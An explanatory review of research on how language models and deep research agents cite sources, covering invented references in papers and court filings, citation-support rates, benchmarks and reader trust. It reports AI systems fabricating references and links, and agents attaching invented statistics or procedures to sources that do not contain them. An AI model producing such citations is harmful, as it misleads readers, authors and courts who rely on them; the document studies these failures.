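van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and gave it one short document. In one run the document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other it was a similar sentence about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. The researchers then used activation patching between the two runs to see which activations changed the model's preference for an opening citation bracket over a full stop.

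Many components affected whether the model produced a citation, and interfering with one attention head in the middle layers removed over 60% of the citation behaviour. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and later layers passed the result to "Uganda" in the question. Swapping the activations at that word between runs was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question was the same in both. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names between the document and the question, and that separate processes may determine whether it cites and what it answers.

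The experiment supports the first conclusion less firmly than it seems. The relevant document always named Uganda and the irrelevant one didn't, so the model could tell them apart just by matching names. A stronger test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. The second conclusion is even more tentative, because the researchers didn't trace how the model produced the answer.

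Amplifying the identified components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations on the simple questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, the same change raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components thus have some effect on harder tasks but account for little of what correct citation requires there.

The experiment used one 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 and one-sentence documents, so it can't show how larger models or models trained to cite decide what to cite. The broader idea that citations can follow matching words has better support, because Wallat and colleagues found similar behaviour in other models, as did Khan and Bhuyan. None of these experiments tested the leading commercial models of 2026.

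### What exact quotations guarantee

Some interfaces, such as Anthropic's Citations API, return the exact span of text behind each statement. One way to do this is to number every sentence in the document, as LongCite does. The model cites them by number only, and a program can then copy out the sentences. GopherCite instead restricted which tokens the model could choose while quoting, so that every quotation matched the source word for word.

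Either method guarantees that the quoted words appear in the document, so the model can't invent a quotation or alter a figure inside one. The reader can also check a sentence instead of a whole page.

The guarantee doesn't cover the model's own sentence, which may go beyond what the quotation supports. A quotation can also mislead without its context. If a page says "Some reviewers wrongly called it the first solo album by a Beatle", quoting only the last seven words would be exact but would reverse the page's meaning. An exact quotation from the old guidebook would still name the Eiffel Tower as the world's tallest structure. A model that learned Harrison's age in training can select the right sentences about his birth and his album without having used them to produce its answer.

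Testing for that last problem requires deleting the quoted text and measuring whether the answer becomes less probable, as SelfCite and ContextCite do. A reader can't run this test with only the quotation, and an outside researcher can run it directly only if the service provides the probabilities the model assigns to its words.

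## Why do models invent references?

Most papers are rare in training text, so a model often can't recall their details. But training text is full of references, and they follow a regular format, so the model can still predict a likely surname, a likely title for the topic and a journal that publishes such work. Each part is plausible given the parts before it, but nothing in this process checks that the whole reference exists.

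In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) found one such reference in a 2025 computing education paper. It credits Andrew Luxton-Reilly, one of those colleagues, with "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study". They could find no paper with that title, and no article in the named proceedings starts on the page given.

Some parts of a reference are harder to recall than others. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for references on 50 computer science topics, without search. When asked for 15 references at a time, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, got about 40% of titles and years right but only 13.1% of author lists, and 8.0% of its references were entirely correct. Authors were the least accurate field for all nine models. One likely reason is that a list contains several names. A model that gets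 each of five names right 70% of the time will get the whole list right only 17% of the time.

### Why the model doesn't decline

Developers train chat models to admit when they don't know something. In 2025 Anthropic published research in its Transformer Circuits Thread that helps explain why this sometimes fails. The researchers traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are patterns in the model's activations that correspond to particular concepts. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. If the model recognises a name in the question, "known answer" features suppress them and the model answers.

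The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a researcher it didn't recognise. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, who is much better known, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Karpathy's name had only weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, and the model then guessed a famous paper from his field. When the researchers turned those features down far enough, the model declined to answer.

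This is good evidence that a familiar name can lead a model to guess, but it comes from one example in a model that is now outdated. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than their usual values to get clear effects, and they think they found only part of the mechanism.

### Invented works, wrong details and bad links

Studies of "hallucinated" references count several different errors. Some cited works are wholly invented. Others are real but cited with wrong details, like the one the model credited to Karpathy, and a reader can usually still find them. A link that doesn't load may be fabricated, or it may be dead, meaning that the page used to exist.

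Models often get reference details wrong even with search. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and author names for each of 931 real papers and asked for full references. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references had no errors. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025–2026 than for older, highly cited ones.

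GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 papers to 34.6% for 2026 papers. The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. But GPT-5's training data ended before either year, so part of the drop probably has another cause, since new papers are also harder to find. Having the models revise their references against records from a bibliographic database raised the share of references without errors to 78.3%.

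### How often models invent references

In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references that two OpenAI models had written from memory. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports those results, and Naser also tested ten newer models without search. The share of references he could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5 (48.8%).

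These rates probably overstate how often the models invented works. They appear to include near matches as hallucinations, but 71 of the 75 near matches that Naser sampled were real works, as were 8 of 75 references with no good match. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

All ten models did worse, by 19 points on average, when the prompt asked for "recent" references instead of "seminal" ones. This fits the explanation based on rare strings, since training text mentions a classic paper far more often than a new one. When at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time, but models are most likely to agree on famous works, which are also the easiest for readers to check.

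Models still invent links when they can search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested about 23,000 links from two deep research agents and eight models with ordinary search. It counted a link as fabricated if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had never saved a copy. By this measure, the agents fabricated 10.7% of their links and the other models 4.8%.

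Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode accounts for that difference. It fabricated 13.3% of its links and supplied nearly three-quarters of all the agents' links. OpenAI's deep research agent fabricated only 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary search. The study therefore doesn't show that research agents in general invent more links. The researchers suggest that Gemini may have blended the addresses of pages it had retrieved, while OpenAI's agent may have cited only pages it had visited, but they couldn't inspect either system. The archive also has gaps, so some links counted as fabricated once led to real pages. All ten systems now have successors.

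Giving GPT-5.1 a tool that tests each link cut the share of broken links in its answers from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool couldn't classify another 19.7% of the links, partly because some sites block automated visits. A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

### Invented references in published papers

Authors made mistakes in references long before chatbots existed, and databases contain errors too. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose listed authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the reference was correct in the paper and wrong only in the publisher's data. A study that counts every mismatch as an invention will therefore overstate how many references models invent.

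Topaz and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2026) audited biomedical references that had a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a PubMed number. They counted a reference as fabricated if the identifier led to a different work and the major databases had no work with the cited title. A reference to a real paper with a mistyped DOI was therefore not counted. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), the audit found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The audit doesn't establish that a language model wrote all of these references, since some may come from paper mills, which sell fake research.

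Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, didn't try to classify individual references. They searched databases for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint collections and PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical papers. Some titles had no match even before chatbots, because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases. The researchers took that earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the rise above it:

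invented references ≈ unmatched references − number expected from the baseline

By August 2025, the excess was between 0.21% and 0.39% of references in three of the collections and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. The researchers estimate 146,932 invented references for the whole of 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. Nearly two-thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where they examined only a 10% sample.

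Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one invented reference had risen by at least 2 percentage points in every collection, or about one paper in 50. The *Lancet* audit's figure for 2025 was much lower, at one in 458. Much of the gap probably comes from invented references without identifiers, which the audit couldn't detect. The baseline method finds those, but it also counts anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022. The main evidence for this method is that the excess was larger in fields where more papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing.

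Models also seem to guess from familiar names when they invent references. The real people credited in invented references had published 68.8% more papers than those credited in comparable real references.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) used a program to search for the references of 17,842 papers from three series of language-processing conferences. The program flagged 2,950 papers with at least one title it couldn't match, and the researchers then searched for the cited works by hand. They counted a reference as invented if they found no such work, or only a similar one that differed in at least two key details. Twenty papers from 2024 contained an invented reference (0.28%), compared with 275 from 2025 (2.59%). These are minimum figures, because the program checked mainly references to certain conferences and preprints.

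Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that contained unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of those references were still present. Invented references can also become harder to detect once they are published. Google Scholar sometimes creates an entry for a work just because papers cite it, so an author who checks an invented title there may find what looks like a record of it.

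### How well do detection tools work?

Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had established by hand that 71 were correct and 33 were invented or had serious errors.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Correct references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
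| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tools that caught nearly all the bad references also flagged about half of the correct ones. Many of these false alarms came from tools misreading the PDF or searching databases that lacked the work. The test is small, but the problem would be worse in ordinary use, where bad references are much rarer. Suppose 10 of 1,000 references are bad. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would catch nearly all 10 but would also flag about 500 correct ones, so only about one flag in 50 would be right.

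Counting the flagged references in each paper helps distinguish invented references from misread titles, because a misread title is usually an isolated error. In Sakai and colleagues' data, only 5% of papers with one flagged reference contained an invented one, compared with 77% of those with four or more. Looking only for papers with several flags would still miss many cases, since two-thirds of the papers with invented references had only one or two.

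### What conferences and preprint servers do about it

Some organisations now penalise authors for invented references. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks for ACL 2026, a leading language-processing conference, found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 accepted papers. Its organisers issued a statement on rejecting such papers without further review. The preprint server arXiv has announced bans for researchers who use invented references.

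Sakai and colleagues argue that an invented reference alone should not bring an immediate penalty, because an author may have copied it in good faith from Google Scholar or a reference manager. They would prefer that authors run a check before submitting. The case for penalties is that authors are responsible for their references and can check in a minute or two that a work exists. Either way, the tools' false-alarm rates make it unfair to reject a paper on a tool's output unless a person has also looked for the cited work.

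### Invented cases in court

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made the problem widely known among lawyers. A New York court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, now keeps a public database of such decisions. Vaquill, a company blog, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

The count covers decisions, not individual fake citations. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, usually a fake citation but sometimes another kind of AI-generated argument. He also includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. The database leaves out fake citations that no judge noticed or wrote about, so it is a poor measure of how common fake citations are. Some of its growth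 must also come from judges checking more carefully.

In October 2025, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes on his blog, found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases. They are less likely than lawyers to have access to a legal database where they can check a case.

Penalties vary. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI, but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they are right on the merits. Some courts now require citations to be checked before filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a rule change requiring filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

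## How faithful are the reports of deep research agents?

Deep research agents usually cite real, relevant pages, but those pages often don't support the claims they are cited for. For *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write research reports. At least 94% of each model's links worked, and over 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements that cited them, depending on the model.

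### How a fact loses its qualifier and its source

An agent plans, searches, reads pages, takes notes, merges them, writes the report and renumbers the citations. The table shows what happens to an invented fact about electric buses at each step.

| Step | What the agent does | The fact after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Splits "Should our town buy electric buses?" into questions about cost and charging | not yet found |
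| Search | Looks for "electric bus running costs" | Snippet: "electric buses cost 30% less to run" |
| Read | Opens the page | "In a trial on flat routes, electric buses cost 30% less to run than diesel ones." |
| Take notes | Summarises the page as source 2 | "Flat-route trial: 30% cheaper to run [2]" |
| Merge notes | Adds the notes on charging, which have their own source 2 | "Electric buses are 30% cheaper to run [2]" |
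| Write | Turns the notes into prose | "Electric buses would cut the town's running costs by 30% [2]." |
| Renumber | Makes one source list for the whole report | The same sentence, now citing the page about charging |

The agent drops the qualifier "on flat routes" when it merges its notes, and the final sentence then applies the result to a town that may be hilly. The link points to the wrong source because two sets of notes used the same number. If the agent had relied on the search snippet, it would never have seen the qualifier.

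*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures in real systems. Reports from MS-Agent sometimes cited the codes of its internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the note-taking agent invented a procedure for resizing a Google computing cluster on a schedule, with commands that don't appear in the documentation it cited. The report-writing agent shortened this to a vaguer claim and kept the link. The claim matched the notes, so comparing the report with the notes would not have exposed the invention.

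### Which agent makes the mistakes?

AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit held the top three places on a leaderboard of open-source research agents in May 2026. Each divides the work among several agents. Searchers condense search results, researchers write notes, and an orchestrator directs the others and produces the final report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

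Hirsch and colleagues checked what each agent wrote against the text it had received, not against the original web pages. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, searched that text for passages supporting a given sentence. A sentence without full support counted as a hallucination. For fully supported sentences, the judge also checked whether the supporting passages had citations and whether the agent had carried those citations over.

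The researchers traced errors in the final report back to where they began, testing the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator's sentence passed the test, they moved back to the agent that had supplied the supporting passage, and continued until they found a mistake or reached a web page. The table gives the results in percent.

| Agent | Its own sentences that contain a mistake | Final-report errors traced to it |
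|---|---|---|
| AI-Q orchestrator | 30.9 | 84.7 |
| AI-Q researcher | 70.8 | 14.8 |
| AI-Q planner | 22.0 | 0 |
| MS-Agent orchestrator | 16.8 | 52.6 |
| MS-Agent reporter | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| MS-Agent researcher | 46.6 | 0 |
| TrajectoryKit orchestrator | 92.5 | 100 |
| TrajectoryKit researcher | 50.0 | 0 |

The last column probably exaggerates the orchestrator's share, because the search for an error starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first mistake. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the figure's citation, the error is counted only against the orchestrator. This could easily happen with AI-Q, whose researcher made mistakes in most of its sentences.

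Most errors in the two stronger systems, AI-Q and MS-Agent, concerned citations. Hallucinations made up about 31% of AI-Q's errors and 11% of MS-Agent's, but 95% of TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit runs every agent on a small model, gpt-oss-20b, and its orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it. Only 7.1% of its sentences that needed a citation had a supporting one, compared with 58.7% for AI-Q and 28.5% for MS-Agent. Yet its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of report quality, so such scores are a poor guide to faithfulness.

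Summarising one page at a time led to mistakes much less often than summarising several together. MS-Agent's searcher made mistakes in 0.9% of its single-page summaries and TrajectoryKit's in 14.9%. AI-Q's searcher, which summarises all the pages from a query together, made mistakes in 62.0% of its summaries. The systems use different models for this step, which may explain part of the gap.

The study covers only 20 questions and leaves out tables. Pairs of people labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, with a third person settling disagreements, and the automated method's labels matched theirs 76% of the time. Nobody checked its labels for the other two systems. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the orchestrator runs on a stronger model than the researcher agents, so the results can't separate the difficulty of a role from the ability of the model performing it.

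### Stopping early, drifting and filling gaps

An agent can also fail by searching badly or by answering a different question than the one asked. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran two research systems on 100 questions each and examined the complete logs for such failures. One report could have several problems.

| Problem | Open Deep Research with GPT-5 | Step Deep Research with Step-3.5-Flash |
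|---|---|---|
| Drifted from the request | 51 | 7 |
| Made claims that its evidence didn't support | 25 | 80 |
| Ignored a contradiction or leaned too heavily on one source | 10 | 23 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

A report that departs from the request can still have perfect citations, so a citation check would miss the most common failure of the first system. The comparison doesn't show which framework is better, because the frameworks also used different models. GPT-5 also judged the reports, and may have scored its own too highly.

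Yu and colleagues also tested search agents, which look for one specific answer. On 100 questions from the XBench-DS benchmark, GPT-5-mini stopped too early 75 times, while MiroThinker-30B did so once. MiroThinker more often overlooked evidence it had already retrieved (18 times). On the harder BrowseComp benchmark, poor queries were the main problem for both agents. Both also relied on search snippets without opening the pages, in 20 and 17 of 100 questions.

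### What the benchmarks score

*DeepResearch Bench* has 100 expert-written tasks across 22 fields. It scores a report's quality against a reference, and separately scores how many citations are useful and how many are accurate. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, usually called ReportEval, that scores quality, repetition and support by sources. DeepTRACE, an audit framework from 2025, also scores one-sided and overconfident answers, which a report can contain even if every citation is sound.

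Perplexity built *DRACO* (2026) from its users' requests, and experts wrote about 39 grading criteria per task. The citation criteria mostly concern whether a report cites the primary documents an expert would expect. *CompareDR* (2026) includes a prompt for grading each claim twice, once against its original citation for citation support and once against all the evidence collected for factual accuracy.

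The published scores for citations therefore measure different things:

| Source of the score | What passes | Systems | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues' ReportEval | A claim that one cited source fully supports, testing each source separately | Four products from 2025 | 55–71% |
| Onweller and colleagues | A statement that one linked page supports, testing each link separately | 11 models from 2025 and 2026 | 39–77% |
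| Hirsch and colleagues | A sentence that all its cited sources together support; uncited sentences fail | Three open-source systems | 7–59% |
| *DRACO* | Citing the expected primary sources | Seven systems | 42–65% |

Small differences in scoring rules can greatly change the measured support rate. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences and one link at the end, and the linked page supports only the last sentence. Onweller and colleagues attach the link to all three sentences, so the support rate is 33%. Attaching it only to the last sentence would give 100%. Testing each link separately also counts a sentence as unsupported if it needs two sources together.

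Support rates and citation-quality scores can rank the same models differently. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support rate that Onweller and colleagues measured (76.8%), but the lowest citation quality of the seven systems in *DRACO* (42.1%). Opus 4.6 had a lower support rate (54.2%) and higher citation quality (56.2%). The tests' different tasks and instructions may explain part of this, but clearly a model can support its statements without citing the sources an expert would choose.

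Scores also depend on which model is the judge. The best system in *DRACO*, Perplexity's research agent running on Opus 4.6, scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order of the systems changed less, though Opus 4.5 moved from below OpenAI's o3 research agent to above it. Perplexity has a conflict of interest in a benchmark that ranks its own product first, but it sent tasks back for revision when its system scored above 90% on them, which would tend to lower its score. ReportEval has a similar conflict, since several of its researchers work at Alibaba, which makes one of the four products.

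The newest models in these comparisons date from early 2026. Onweller and colleagues report support rates of 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 54.2% for Opus 4.6, 48.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47.7% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, reached 58.8%, so newer versions were not reliably better. All these models now have successors, whose rates could be quite different.

### Does more searching make a report more faithful?

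Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, an agent could make. The table shows the percentage of statements that the linked pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6 | 45.9 | 38.0 | 37.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0 | 74.4 | 61.2 | 58.7 | 57.9 |

The average fall from 2 calls to 150 is 42 percentage points, which the paper gives as "42%". The researchers blame information overload, because the agent has to keep more facts and sources apart. But an agent that has made two searches also has less to report and may stick to simple claims. A longer report could have a lower support rate and still contain more supported claims. Some scores may also be based on few citations. For example, the 78.6% for GPT-5.4 could come from 11 supported statements out of 14, though larger samples could give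 the same figure.

Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, separated faithfulness from coverage by keeping the model and the documents fixed. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote cited briefs on 63 questions, each taken from the title and abstract of a different paper. The collection held 1,062 papers, including everything those 63 papers cited. Coverage was the share of a paper's references that the model also cited. Chaganti varied how much of each source the model saw and whether it was given the right papers or the ones the retriever found.

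| Sources | Characters shown per source | Claims supported (%) | Right papers cited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 400 | 44.6 | 40.3 |
| Retrieved | 1,500 | 58.1 | 39.6 |
| Right papers supplied | 400 | 36.7 | 62.5 |
| Right papers supplied | 1,500 | 58.0 | 60.4 |

Showing the model longer extracts from each source made its reports more faithful but did not improve coverage. Coverage improved when the model was given the right papers, though faithfulness did not, and with short extracts the support rate fell. The retriever found only 43% of the right papers, and the model cited more than 90% of the ones it found, so nearly all the lost coverage came from retrieval. A second verifier confirmed the benefit of longer extracts. The extracts always began at the start of a paper, so the benefit may come from reading past the abstract rather than from length itself.

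Chaganti didn't vary the number of searches, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence on the question. Together with the results on tool calls, it suggests that more searching can improve coverage by finding sources the agent would have missed, but doesn't make the agent represent them more accurately. Reading more of each page is the better way to improve faithfulness, at least for a small model that sees only short extracts.

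### Which remedies work?

One remedy is to keep each claim next to its source until the agent writes the report. Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes that AI-Q's orchestrator receives with extracts from the pages those notes cited. On 50 questions, the share of fully supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and report quality barely changed. The share was 69.6% when they kept the original notes and told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. The standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so chance could explain either gain. The instruction did change the orchestrator's behaviour, since sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13% of its errors.

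A system can also allow citations only to pages that the agent has opened. AI-Q's orchestrator receives a list of page titles and addresses, so without this rule it could cite a page based only on its title. The rule should prevent invented links, but there is only indirect evidence that it makes cited pages more likely to support the claims. In Walters and colleagues' study of search snippets, answers that cited an opened page were less often out of date than answers based on snippets alone. An agent can still drop a page's qualifiers after opening it, as the bus example shows.

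Checking claims after writing has a larger measured effect, but it reduces coverage. In a separate test with short briefs, Chaganti used a verifier to find weak claims and then tried three ways to repair them.

| | Claims supported (%) | Right papers cited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 43.7 | 38.5 |
| Delete weak claims | 68.9 | 26.7 |
| Rewrite them | 65.9 | 29.9 |
| Attach other citations | 67.2 | 27.5 |

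Chaganti multiplies the two rates for each brief. The repaired briefs scored slightly higher than the draft, at 0.184 to 0.197 compared with 0.168, but the difference may be noise, and Chaganti concludes that no repair beat the draft by this measure. Deleting claims is still worthwhile where a false statement does more harm than a missing one.

Stronger models may be better at checking than these figures suggest. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) describes a test in which current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, judged whether earlier papers had studied a research question. In a separate checking step on questions answered with live search, the systems rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims. This count excludes claims from Astra's answers. It also doesn't measure how many correct claims a checker rejects, which developers need to know. *Do You Need a Frontier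 Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) provides 624 pairs of claims and citations that can be used to measure how often a checker rejects wrong claims and correct ones. Most pairs are sound, and the rest have planted errors or sources that don't support the claim.

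## How do readers use citations?

People rarely open the sources behind an AI summary, but citations can still affect whether they believe it. Experiments have found that adding links makes people trust an answer more, and that few people notice when a link is bad.

### How often people open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the browsing records of 900 American adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. About 18% of those searches produced an AI summary. When a results page had a summary, people clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits and an ordinary result in 8%. They clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

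Pew's 1% figure may be slightly too low. Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, and it collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, when Google may have cited different pages. The gap between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that summaries reduce clicking, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of search than others. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who types one or two words may be looking for a particular website and would click anyway.

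Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans, who installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one randomly chosen group, the extension hid Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95% of people in that group and the comparison group either noticed no change or weren't sure. The table shows the average number of clicks to outside websites per search.

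| Type of search | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All searches that triggered an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No overview triggered (nothing to hide) | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Overviews therefore cut clicks by about 38%, and almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page. Agarwal and Sen later revised the figure to 39.8%. They also report that links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. That is roughly 3 to 10 clicks per 100 overviews, depending on which clicks the 8% covers. This is more than Pew found, but people still read most overviews without opening a cited page.

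### What a missing click means

Readers may skip a link for reasons other than misplaced trust in the answer. Someone who wants to know when a film came out may need only the year. Someone else may distrust the summary and ignore it, or check it with another search. Even on Pew's pages without a summary, 85% of visits led to no click on a result.

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who saw overviews were as satisfied with their searches as people who didn't, but the survey didn't measure whether they had found the right answer. People who saw overviews and still clicked through didn't stay longer on the websites they visited, which suggests that overviews weren't mainly removing idle clicks and leaving the more serious visits.

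A reader's trust is misplaced when they believe a wrong answer. Opening the source would help only if the page revealed the error. Browsing records don't show any of this, so researchers have to ask people what they believe.

### Do citations raise trust when they are wrong?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers came with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small number that displayed a web address when the participant pointed at it. Some participants got addresses from a Google search on the answer, while others got addresses taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

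Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one citation and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13.

According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. The paper's direct comparison covers only answers whose random citations participants had checked. Trust ratings for those answers averaged 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

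The gap between relevant and random citations is also hard to explain. Participants checked a citation in only about 10% of cited answers. In the rest, they saw the same small numbers whether the citations were relevant or random. The few checked answers didn't score low enough to account for the gap, so much of it may come from chance differences between the people in each group. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as ratings from ten people, which makes such differences look more significant than they are.

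Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers that Google's AI search had written to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime. Some participants saw an answer with links, and others saw the same wording without them. Links raised participants' trust in the answer and their willingness to share it. For seven of the questions, some participants saw a version in which the researchers had replaced one link with a broken, irrelevant or invented one. On average, this made no difference to trust.

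This doesn't show that people knowingly accept bad sources, because the researchers changed only one link in each answer and participants had to investigate it to discover the fault. The researchers left the other two answers alone because Google's original versions already contained invented references. The benefit of adding links varied by topic and was significant for only three of the nine: inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI.

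### Votes for answers with more links

People also seem to prefer answers with more citations when they compare two side by side. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 24,069 conversations on a public website where users put a question to two anonymous search models. Users voted on the answers in 12,652 cases. The researchers then estimated how different features of an answer related to its chance of winning:

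log-odds that A beats B = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + β × (A's citations − B's citations, rescaled)

The coefficient (β) for the number of citations was 0.209, so if two models are equally strong, an answer that leads by one rescaled unit of citations has a 55% chance of winning. The coefficient for length was larger, at 0.334.

For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported its claim. Users favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on users' preferences.

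These results are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. An answer with more citations usually makes more claims, and users may have been voting for the extra content. The experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues supports this explanation, because changing only the number of citations from one to five made no clear difference. But users still penalized irrelevant citations little, if at all, so training a model on their votes would probably not teach it to leave such citations out.

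### What experts noticed when they checked

People who know a subject and have time to look at the sources find many faults. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, a study later published at the FAccT conference in 2025, observed 21 people who had a doctorate or other research expertise. In 90-minute sessions, each person used Google and one of three AI search tools (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or You Chat) while describing their thoughts aloud. They asked questions from their own field and questions about public debates. The researchers grouped the complaints into 16 types, including these:

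| Complaint | People who raised it (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Answers lacked detail | 21 |
| Cited sources didn't support the statement, or the answer misread them | 21 |
| Answers to debated questions gave one side | 19 |
| Answers took only the convenient parts of a source | 19 |
| Answers drew on too few sources | 19 |
| Claims had no citation | 18 |
| Wording was too confident | 16 |
| Checking the answer was extra work | 14 |

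These are counts of people, so they don't show how often each fault occurred. The tools have also changed since 2024. But the sessions show why a quick look at the citations can mislead. One participant found a true statement that was absent from the page it cited. Others found several numbered sources with the same text, which made the evidence look broader than it was.

Participants opened about one source per answer with the AI tools and nearly four per search with Google. This difference isn't a fair measure of how carefully they checked, because Google users often have to open a page to get any answer, and the AI tools displayed only about four sources on average.

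Participants using the AI tools opened an average of 0.48 sources when their question matched their own view, such as a zoo supporter asking why zoos should exist, and 1.72 when it went against their view. The tools' answers tended to support whatever view the question implied, so people checked least when the answer was likely to agree with them. Readers are therefore especially likely to miss errors that support what they already believe.

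### What would help readers catch errors?

A good design should make readers doubt wrong claims more than right ones, so a fall in overall trust isn't enough to judge it. In an invented example, readers believe 80% of the right claims in an answer and 60% of the wrong ones. A warning above every answer might lower these figures to 65% and 45%, making readers more sceptical but no better at telling right from wrong. Marking the doubtful claims might instead lower them to 78% and 35%, which would mean readers had become better at telling right from wrong.

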